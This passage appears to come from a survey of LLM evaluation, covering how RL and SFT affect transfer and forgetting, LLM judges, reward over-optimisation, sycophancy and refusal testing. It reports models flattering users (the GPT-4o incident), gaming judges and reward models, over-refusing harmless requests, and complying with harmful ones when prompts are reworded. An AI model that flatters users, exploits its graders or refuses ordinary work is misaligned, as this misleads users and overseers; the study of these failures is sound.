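| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
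| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on every benchmark. The SFT models improved on most of the mathematics tests, but their average on the non-reasoning tasks fell from 45.7 to 21.1 (think) and 29.0 (no-think). Huan and colleagues conclude that the gains from RL carry over to other tasks, while SFT often makes a model lose general abilities.

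The paper gives the RL model's average on the other reasoning tasks as 60.0, but the model's four scores average 51.0. The reported 5.1-point lead over SFT is also much too small for an average of 60.0.

### Recomputing the Transferability Index

To summarise these results, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index (TI). For each group of benchmarks g, they first calculate the average relative gain:

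ΔR(g) = average over the group of (trained score − starting score) / starting score

They then divide it by the relative gain in mathematics:

TI(g) = 100 × ΔR(g) / ΔR(mathematics)

A positive index is supposed to mean that the gains carried over. The no-think SFT model has an index of +741.5 on other reasoning, by far the highest of the three. Its scores changed by +14% on GPQA, −21% on LiveCodeBench, +548% on ACPBench and −7% on HeadQA, an average of +134%. The index is this average divided by the model's average relative gain in mathematics, which was only 18%, and multiplied by 100. Without ACPBench, the index would be −24.9.

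| Model | TI, other reasoning (printed) | Recomputed | Without ACPBench | TI, non-reasoning (printed) | Without CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, think | +68.6 | +85.7 | −0.5 | −41.2 | −37.4 |
| SFT, no-think | +741.5 | +741.5 | −24.9 | −250.2 | −246.7 |
| RL | +79.6 | +83.9 | +15.0 | +29.3 | +4.6 |

Two of the printed index values don't match the scores. When they are recomputed, the think SFT model is slightly ahead of the RL model on other reasoning tasks, although the RL model did better on three of the four benchmarks. The RL model's positive index on non-reasoning tasks comes mostly from CoQA, where its score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Its gain on IFEval was 0.8 points, well within the noise for a test with just over 500 prompts.

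An average of relative gains gives most weight to the benchmarks with the lowest starting scores. One extra point raises the score by 10% on CoQA but only 1.4% on IFEval. Low starting scores are also the most likely to reflect formatting problems. This seems to have happened on ACPBench, where the starting score on multiple-choice questions was 10.7%, lower than most guessing strategies would score. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured the same starting model at 54.3%. Their RL model reached 66.1%, close to the 65.4% in the original study, so the two studies differ mainly in the score before training.

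Dividing by the gain in mathematics also distorts the index, because a model that improves little at mathematics gets a higher score. If the no-think model had matched the RL model's relative gain in mathematics, its index on other reasoning would have been 76 instead of 741.5.

Changes in percentage points are easier to interpret. On the other reasoning tasks, excluding ACPBench, the RL model gained an average of 9.5 points, while the SFT models changed by +0.9 and −0.9. On the non-reasoning tasks, excluding CoQA, the RL model gained 4.0 points, while the SFT models lost 29.9 and 20.6. The RL model's advantage in this experiment is therefore real, but there is much stronger evidence that it kept its non-reasoning abilities than that it improved them.

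### Why RL might cause less forgetting

Huan and colleagues suggest that RL changes the model less than SFT does. On MATH-500, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for the no-think SFT model. On IFEval, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. In one example, a user asks for an email telling their boss they are quitting. In the RL model's response, 14 tokens had a different rank among the starting model's predictions. An SFT model's response had 158 such tokens, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm".

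*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes this to the source of the training answers. RL is on-policy, meaning that it trains the model on its own current answers, so it mostly makes some of those answers more likely. SFT pulls the model towards whatever the examples contain.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged, the model will use A 75% of the time and B 25%, and its KL divergence from the starting model will be log(1/0.4), or 0.92. SFT on method B alone would also produce perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to whichever fully correct model has the smallest divergence.

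They also trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When performance on the new task was similar, the RL models kept much more of their earlier ability. The divergence on the new task, measured in the opposite direction from the example, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

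As a more direct test in the image experiment, the researchers also worked out which set of correct labels would move the model least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. This is good evidence that how far the model moves matters more than the algorithm, at least in a very small model.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. RL caused less forgetting than SFT, and removing the KL penalty mostly made little difference. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused forgetting when the starting model had generated all of them, but much less when the researchers had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

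### Later comparisons of SFT and RL

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer from SFT by training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics for one epoch (one pass through the data). When they continued to eight epochs, scores on several other tasks fell at first and later recovered. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the IFEval score fell from 54.8 to 42.1 after 40 steps and ended at 56.6 after 640. The 14-billion-parameter model finished above its starting scores in programming, science and instruction following, although long-reasoning SFT made it comply with harmful requests more often. Huan and colleagues had stopped after 1.5 epochs, so they may have tested their SFT models near the low point.

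The SFT models' HaluEval scores of 2.3 and 3.3 are more likely to result from the scoring program failing to find the answers in their outputs than from short training. Ren and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.0 after one epoch. HaluEval asks for a judgement between factual and invented content, so even guessing should score far above 3%. Such a scoring failure would still matter to someone using that output format, but it wouldn't show that the models had lost the underlying ability.

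Ren and colleagues also compared SFT and GRPO using the same starting model, questions and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including GPQA Diamond, where it scored 63.3 against 51.2 for the better of two GRPO versions. Results on general abilities were mixed. But SFT had the advantage of training on a stronger model's solutions, and the GRPO run was weak, reaching only 19.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7% for Huan and colleagues' RL model. RL runs vary so much that one comparison can't show which method transfers better.

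The source of the SFT data matters as well. Ren and colleagues report that *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that different example solutions can substantially change the gap between SFT and RL. This fits their own experiments, in which human-written solutions of uneven quality lowered most scores, while verified solutions with long reasoning raised many of them.

Cheng and colleagues ran the closest replication. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' data and repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows selected changes in percentage points.

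| Benchmark | Qwen, RL | Qwen, SFT | Gemma, RL | Gemma, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +11.9 | +12.2 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | +18.8 | +48.7 | +2.5 | +5.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | +5.9 | −10.6 | +0.3 | −21.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | +4.9 | +13.7 | −2.2 | −5.3 |
| ACPBench | +11.8 | +7.5 | −4.3 | −19.7 |
| ToolUse | −8.2 | −26.8 | +9.3 | −34.0 |
| CoQA | +41.8 | −10.2 | +26.3 | −50.7 |
| MC-TACO | +13.5 | +16.7 | −8.4 | −9.1 |
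| IFEval | −6.6 | −44.2 | −1.2 | −45.4 |
| HaluEval | −6.7 | −35.8 | −1.0 | −61.2 |

RL again did less damage than SFT on most tasks, though both SFT models' HaluEval scores fell to exactly zero, which again suggests a problem with reading the answers. But RL no longer improved everything, and it made Qwen worse at using tools and following instructions. The two RL models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, sometimes by very little.

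These losses would not be visible in the Transferability Index. Qwen's index on the four non-reasoning tasks, calculated from Cheng and colleagues' scores with their mathematics tests, is about +125, even though its scores fell on two of the tasks. Without CoQA, the index is about −1.

### When RL causes losses

Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the strategies that training favours. They prove, in a simplified setting, that RL on one set of problems shifts a model towards the strategies that worked there, while keeping those strategies in the same proportions to each other. Suppose that on a new problem a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and mathematics training leaves only A and B. If only B works on this problem, the chance of using a working strategy rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. If only C works, it falls from 20% to zero.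 Staying close to the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular ability survives.

The answers they examined fit this account. Across 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, mathematics training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. A language model classified the strategies.

The KL penalty isn't a complete safeguard either. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that open reasoning models had lost some ability in perception and faithfulness. They point out that developers calculate the penalty on the training problems, so it doesn't directly protect behaviour on other kinds of prompt.

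Losses on other tasks are usually small when the training task doesn't conflict with what the model already knows. In *CFA* (2026), text-only RL on several ordinary tasks never lowered another benchmark score by more than 7.2% of its starting value. But when the researchers trained a model on arithmetic with redefined operators, its GSM8K score fell from 25.5 to 13.8. In models that process images, RL on a single kind of task cut some perception scores by up to 67.4%, but the suite's average stayed flat because unrelated scores rose.

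Training can also make a model worse at some mathematics problems. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes RLVR as a turnover in which the model learns to solve some training problems and stops solving others. The average score rises if the gains outnumber the losses, so a higher average does not rule out losses.

### What mathematics scores can support

A well-measured gain on a mathematics suite is evidence that a model has improved at short-answer problems like those tested. It also makes some improvement in programming or science more plausible, particularly after RL on a Qwen base model. But Gemma's science score fell slightly after RL on the same problems, so a developer still has to test programming and science before claiming an improvement in them.

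We can't tell from mathematics scores whether a model reasons better in general or has kept its other abilities, or even which of two models does better in these respects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the SFT version of Qwen beat the RL version by 30 points on AIME 2024 but lost to it by 38 on IFEval. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found a similar reversal in formal logic. SFT scored 97.3% on new problems of the trained type, compared with 90.3% for RL, but it caused severe forgetting of general reasoning.

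To claim that training preserved other abilities, researchers need to test each one before and after training and report the largest drop as well as the average. Even then, the claim covers only the abilities tested. Huan and colleagues' 12 benchmarks, for instance, do not test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Cheng and colleagues found that their RL versions of both Qwen and Gemma had become worse at refusing them.

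## How can helpfulness be measured?

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer. Of the customer prompts OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% were requests for generated text, such as a story, and another 11.2% were requests for ideas, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

An answer can be unhelpful in different ways, which need different tests. Suppose a student asks for a 200-word summary of a history chapter. The assistant might miss the chapter's main argument, which a careful reader would notice. It might write 350 words, which a program can detect. Or it might write an excellent summary of the right length when the student needed to practise summarising. To detect that last failure, a researcher has to consider how the answer affects the student as well as whether it matches the request.

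### Preferred answers and lower scores

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They expected a helpful assistant to make a clear and concise attempt at the task, ask for missing information, and ideally redirect an ill-informed request, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. They acknowledged that the criteria can conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something dangerous. Declining harmless requests also makes an assistant less helpful.

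Fine-tuning can make people prefer a model's outputs while lowering its benchmark scores, as happened with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its outputs 85% of the time over those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without the fine-tuning. They even preferred the outputs of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But RLHF lowered scores on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a common-sense test (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning, without lowering labeller preference.

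RLHF doesn't always lower performance on capability benchmarks. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that its large RLHF models beat plain language models on virtually all capability tests. Training on benchmark tasks did less than RLHF to make models helpful to OpenAI's customers. InstructGPT beat an SFT baseline in 73% of comparisons on customer prompts, while two versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on collections of public language tasks beat the same baseline in only 27% and 30%.

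### From two answers to a score

In a preference test, two models answer the same prompt, and a person or an LLM judge picks the better answer without being told which model wrote it. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie usually counted as half a win.

If many models meet in different pairings, researchers can fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one rating, R. They choose the ratings so that this formula matches the observed results as closely as possible:

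P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings imply a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points implies 64%, and a lead of 400 implies 91%. A single rating can't represent a model that usually wins on code but loses on poetry, so the ranking depends on the mix of prompts.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularised LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, leaving out ties. These are the main tests that followed from that work or developed alongside it:

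| Test | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | none in the usual version | GPT-4 | average mark out of 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from real users | an early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 500 newer difficult prompts and 250 for creative writing | o3-mini on the difficult prompts | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | win rate |
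| Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and then Arena | whatever visitors type | another model on the site | the visitor | Bradley–Terry rating |

A win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so small gains are no easier to establish than on MATH-500.

One advantage of arenas is that people judge answers to their own questions. But visitors often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and a developer can train a model to appeal to them. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in one arena. The arena's operators later said Meta had customised it for human preference, and the version Meta released publicly ranked 32nd.

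### What sways a judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of deliberately similar pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. It gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and when its verdicts differed, it usually favoured the answer shown first. An early Claude model was consistent 24% of the time. These figures overstate the problem for answers that clearly differ in quality. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

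The judging prompt also affects the grades. GPT-4 wrongly graded 14 of 20 answers to mathematics questions with the default prompt, but only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. According to Tu and colleagues, small changes, such as to the random seed or the placement of instructions, can shift LLM-judged scores by as much as the gains that papers report. They recommend repeating the evaluation with altered prompts and publishing the agreement between judges.

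Judges also tend to favour longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues told the same GPT-4 model to be either concise or verbose. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression in which the log-odds of winning depend on the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt, then predict the win rate with the length difference set to zero. For example, if a model's log-odds on a typical prompt are 0.6 and its extra length contributes 0.5, the correction lowers its win rate from 65% to 52%.

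With the correction, the range between concise and verbose narrowed to 41.9–51.6%, and AlpacaEval's rankings matched Chatbot Arena's more closely. The closer match is limited evidence for the correction, because human voters also favour longer responses. When Chatbot Arena's operators added length and formatting to their rating model in 2024, length had a far larger effect than lists, headings or bold text.

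Correcting for length and formatting doesn't protect a judge from answers designed to fool it. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) submitted the same text in reply to every AlpacaEval prompt. The text answered none of the prompts, but its structure confused the judge about which answer it was marking, and it got a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%.

### When the judge resembles the reward model

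RL fine-tuning can find such weaknesses without anyone intending it, and the result is over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose, reached a peak and fell. For reinforcement learning, its score approximately followed

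R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative, α − β − β log d, to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Training past that point makes the answers worse by the standard the researchers care about.

A benchmark can detect over-optimisation only if its judge doesn't share the reward model's mistakes. The more closely the judge resembles the reward model, the more the suite rewards over-optimisation. Suppose that late in training the true quality of a model's answers falls by 2 points, but the reward model adds 5 points for confident, flattering prose, so the reward rises by 3. A judge with the same bias would also report a gain of 3, while a judge without it would report a loss of 2.

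A benchmark's judge is commonly somewhat similar to the labeler of a model's preference data, because developers often use language models to do the labeling. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues labeled preferences with GPT-4o, and AlpacaEval 2's judge is the closely related GPT-4 Turbo. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's AlpacaEval score rose from 12.4 to 33.5 during preference training. Much of that gain may well be real, but ratings from humans or from another company's model would be better evidence.

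### Instructions a program can check

Rule-checked tests score outputs with a program instead of a judge. IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Strict scoring checks the output as written, while loose scoring also accepts an output that passes after the program removes, for example, an introductory line or formatting marks.

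IFEval has only 25 kinds of constraint, and developers have trained on them heavily. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues therefore wrote 58 new ones for a benchmark called IFBench (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. They attached the constraints to 300 unpublished user prompts, and people checked that each combination made sense. Models with 2 billion parameters were already scoring above 80% on IFEval, but leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

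The team then used RLVR to teach a model to follow constraints, using IFEval's constraints and 29 others that don't appear in IFBench. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 checkpoint from after preference training.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| After RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
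| After RLVR with an added reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported |

The 19-point gain on IFBench is good evidence of a general skill, because it is far larger than the noise on 300 prompts and was measured on constraints the model had not trained on. But the model's AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third. In one extreme case, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required certain keywords, and the model only repeated the keywords in bold. When GPT-4.1 judged answers to the prompts with the constraints removed, it also preferred the starting model's answers.

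To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scored the answer as a whole. When the constraint checker gave an output a positive reward V, the final reward was V + 1 if the reward model scored the output above 7 and V − 0.5 otherwise. This recovered most of the AlpacaEval score but lost about three quarters of the IFBench gain, though the paper describes the IFBench score as "slightly lower". The two runs also differed in length and other settings, so the added reward may not explain the whole difference.

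A simple program can't check many real instructions, such as "keep the tone friendly". *VerIF* (2025) used code to check the constraints that code can verify and a language model to check the rest. A model trained with both checks scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% when trained without the code and 74.7% when trained without the language model.

A model can score high on these tests without being a good assistant. Pyatkin and colleagues also applied RLVR to a base version of Qwen2.5-7B without supervised fine-tuning first. The resulting model scored 87.8 on IFEval but 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

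### Does reasoning training weaken instruction following?

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, RL on mathematics lowered Qwen3-14B's IFEval score by 6.6 points. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect more directly with MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with added constraints, such as answering in Chinese or without capital letters. A response counts as successful if it meets every constraint, whether or not the answer is right. The best of 23 reasoning models met every constraint in 50.7% of its responses.

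They also trained four Qwen base models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems:

| Starting model | MathIF, before | MathIF, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 32.6 |

All four MathIF scores fell, but only the drop for Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 successful prompts to 44, is too large to easily attribute to chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded on only two fewer prompts. These were also base models that already followed instructions poorly, so the experiment is weak evidence about how RL affects a finished assistant.

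Long reasoning may weaken an instruction's influence on the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, its MathIF score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many instructions that it had previously missed.

A second line of evidence comes from prompting. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that telling models to reason step by step lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models, in one case from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reasoning helped with some formatting rules, but it also led models to add explanations that broke limits on length or content. Scores differed much less between ordinary models and their reasoning-trained counterparts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%. Most of the decline in this study thus came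 from prompting models to reason, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of RL.

Instructions about the reasoning itself seem even harder to follow. *ReasonIF* (2025) tests requests such as reasoning in a particular language, and no open model complied more than 25% of the time.

The loss appears to depend on what training rewards. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) rewarded instruction following using signals from the reasoning models themselves, and improved instruction following while maintaining reasoning performance. Tu and colleagues recommend either including instructions in the reward or testing instruction following separately. The fall in AlpacaEval scores after training on constraints shows how much a reward can miss, so a separate test seems necessary even when the reward includes instructions.

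### When users approve of worse answers

Preference tests rely on the assumption that people choose answers that are good for them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't, breaks that assumption.

The best-known case began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

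The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The user trial was a poor check on a reward built from user approval because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI has since said that it will include sycophancy in its release tests and allow problems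 with a model's behaviour to block a launch.

Several tests measure sycophancy. SycEval challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful objections and counts how often it abandons a correct answer. In a test by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their beliefs and then asks for the model's opinion on a disputed question. A neutral model would agree with the user half the time. ELEPHANT measures whether a model giving personal advice validates the user, avoids clear guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes some newer tests that count how many turns of pressure a model withstands before it changes its position.

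In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the first three tests on saved copies of open models from each stage of training. Training for two of the model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, ended with an RLVR stage. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | OLMo 3, after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Tülu 3, after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
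| SycEval | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was present after SFT, and Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not its main cause. This doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause, because none of the preference stages they tested used reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the SFT data included text from commercial models that had themselves been through preference training. For RLVR, the clearest result is OLMo 3's rise of 11.7 points on the Perez test. The other changes at that stage were much smaller, so a developer can't assume that verifiable rewards will increase sycophancy or that they will leave it unchanged.

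These tests can also penalise reasonable agreement. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how prompt wording changes sycophancy scores, counts any agreement with the assumption-laden statements in one of its datasets as sycophantic. To separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) labels the validity of the user's claim in each of 3,298 test messages. Its test set, SycoDrift, counts a failure only when the model should have challenged the claim.

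The same paper has direct evidence that a judge's instructions can teach sycophancy. The researchers had Claude write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised any that "challenge the user's position". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on each rubric and, separately, on one that prioritised the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The original rubric produced more of it for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training. The researchers had picked values likely to cause the problem, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects, so the result shows that rubrics can have this effect but not how often they do. A benchmark that used the supportiveness rubric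 would have scored the extra agreement as an improvement.

Human votes also favor agreement somewhat. In Chatbot Arena data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time. The gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For such claims in a dataset designed to collect more diverse preferences, the preferred answer was slightly more often the less agreeable one. Who votes and what instructions they receive therefore affect how much a preference test rewards flattery.

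Tests that omit information about the user can understate inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, placing a short user profile before the message raised it by 7.0 points on average, and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini.

### Testing for effects on the user

A rubric-based test lists what a good answer to each prompt should and shouldn't contain, rather than asking a judge which answer is better. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for recommending urgent care, 5 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and −6 for false reassurance. A response that recommends urgent care but also falsely reassures the patient gets (10 − 6)/15, or 27%. A preference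 judge might have rewarded the reassurance. Rubric-based tests still depend on an LLM judge, but the judge answers narrower questions, and readers can see which criterion a model failed.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* applies a similar method to a much wider range of effects. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used it to evaluate ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. A language model plays a teenager or an adult and applies pressure over several turns, and a judge decides whether a particular behaviour occurred. The benchmark covers 460 desirable behaviours, such as guiding a student towards a solution, and 349 undesirable ones, such as encouraging emotional dependence.

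Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. A suite that tested only for helpful behaviour would therefore miss most of the difference between these models. Part of the contrast could come from the scoring, since a model that writes more has more chances to show both desirable and undesirable behaviours.

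Models scored lowest on learning and skill development, where they avoided undesirable behaviour 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a model asked a student for ideas and later supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. A preference test might reward that essay because the student asked for it.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that the majority view of outside experts matched the judge's verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, though on some behaviours the experts agreed poorly with one another. It describes the conversations as stress tests, so the benchmark's percentages don't estimate how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use. They also measure what models do, not what happens to people afterwards, so researchers would have to test a student to find out whether the student learned less.

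## How can refusal behaviour be measured?

Helpfulness tests usually reward a model for doing what the user asked, so they give little information about whether it refuses requests that it should. A model can fail by complying with a harmful request, such as one for a convincing phishing email, or by refusing a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. The second error is called over-refusal. Declining because the answer is unknown is called abstention and needs separate tests.

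Researchers report each error as a rate, and a useless model can score perfectly on either:

| Model | Harmful requests it helps with | Harmless requests it declines |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Complies with everything | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses at random, half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Writes gibberish | 0% | 0% |
| Ideal assistant | 0% | 0% |

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes two models that, after training on refusals, helped with none of the harmful prompts in a benchmark. It took a further test on 200 ordinary instructions to show that neither model was refusing only harmful requests.

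A model that writes only gibberish scores perfectly on both harmful compliance and refusal of harmless requests, because it never helps and never declines. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) raised the sampling temperature of an OLMo 3 model to 1.6. Its rate of fulfilling harmful requests fell to zero, but only because its output had broken down. A suite therefore also needs to measure how useful a model's answers to harmless requests are.

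### Tests for each error

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench measure compliance with harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts on subjects such as hate, non-violent crime and illegal goods. The March 2025 release of SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of 44 categories, so researchers can see which subjects a model handles badly. HarmBench includes a set of harmful behaviours and a classifier that detects whether an output carries one out. Researchers often use the classifier on other prompts.

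Good assistants have low rates on these tests, so small changes are hard to detect. A rate of 5% on SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts has a standard error of about 1 point. The rate also depends heavily on how the requests are worded. Latif and colleagues tried 20 ways of rewording SORRY-Bench, and the most effective one raised the rate for one small Qwen model from 13.1% to 91.5%.

XSTest, OR-Bench and the benign part of WildJailbreak measure over-refusal. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like the one about Python, along with harmful prompts for contrast. OR-Bench is mostly harmless prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used it to compare models before and after instruction tuning, and found that the tuning which made them safer also made them decline more harmless requests. WildJailbreak's benign part includes harmless requests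 written in the elaborate style of attempts to get around safeguards, which test whether a model reacts to the style or to the request.

XSTest and WildJailbreak each contain both harmful and harmless prompts. A high refusal rate is good on the harmful prompts but bad on the harmless ones, so a score labelled only with the benchmark's name is ambiguous.

### How a grader decides

The simplest grader searches the output for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't". HarmBench uses a language model to classify whether the output is an instance of the harmful behaviour. Its rules exclude vague or very short instances and text that only discusses the behaviour. If the request is for a program, the output has to contain code.

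Other graders use a scale. For their training experiments, Latif and colleagues had a language model grade responses to harmful requests from 1, for a refusal or a response with no substantive harmful content, to 5, for complete and usable help. The tone makes no difference. Applied to a request for a phishing email, these rules would give roughly the following results:

| Response | Phrase search | HarmBench's rules | Five-point scale |
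|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | refusal | not harmful | 1 |
| "Sorry, I can't encourage this, but here is one", then a complete email | refusal | harmful | 5 |
| A vague outline with no usable text | no refusal | not harmful | 3 |
| Advice on how to recognise phishing emails | no refusal | not harmful | 1 |

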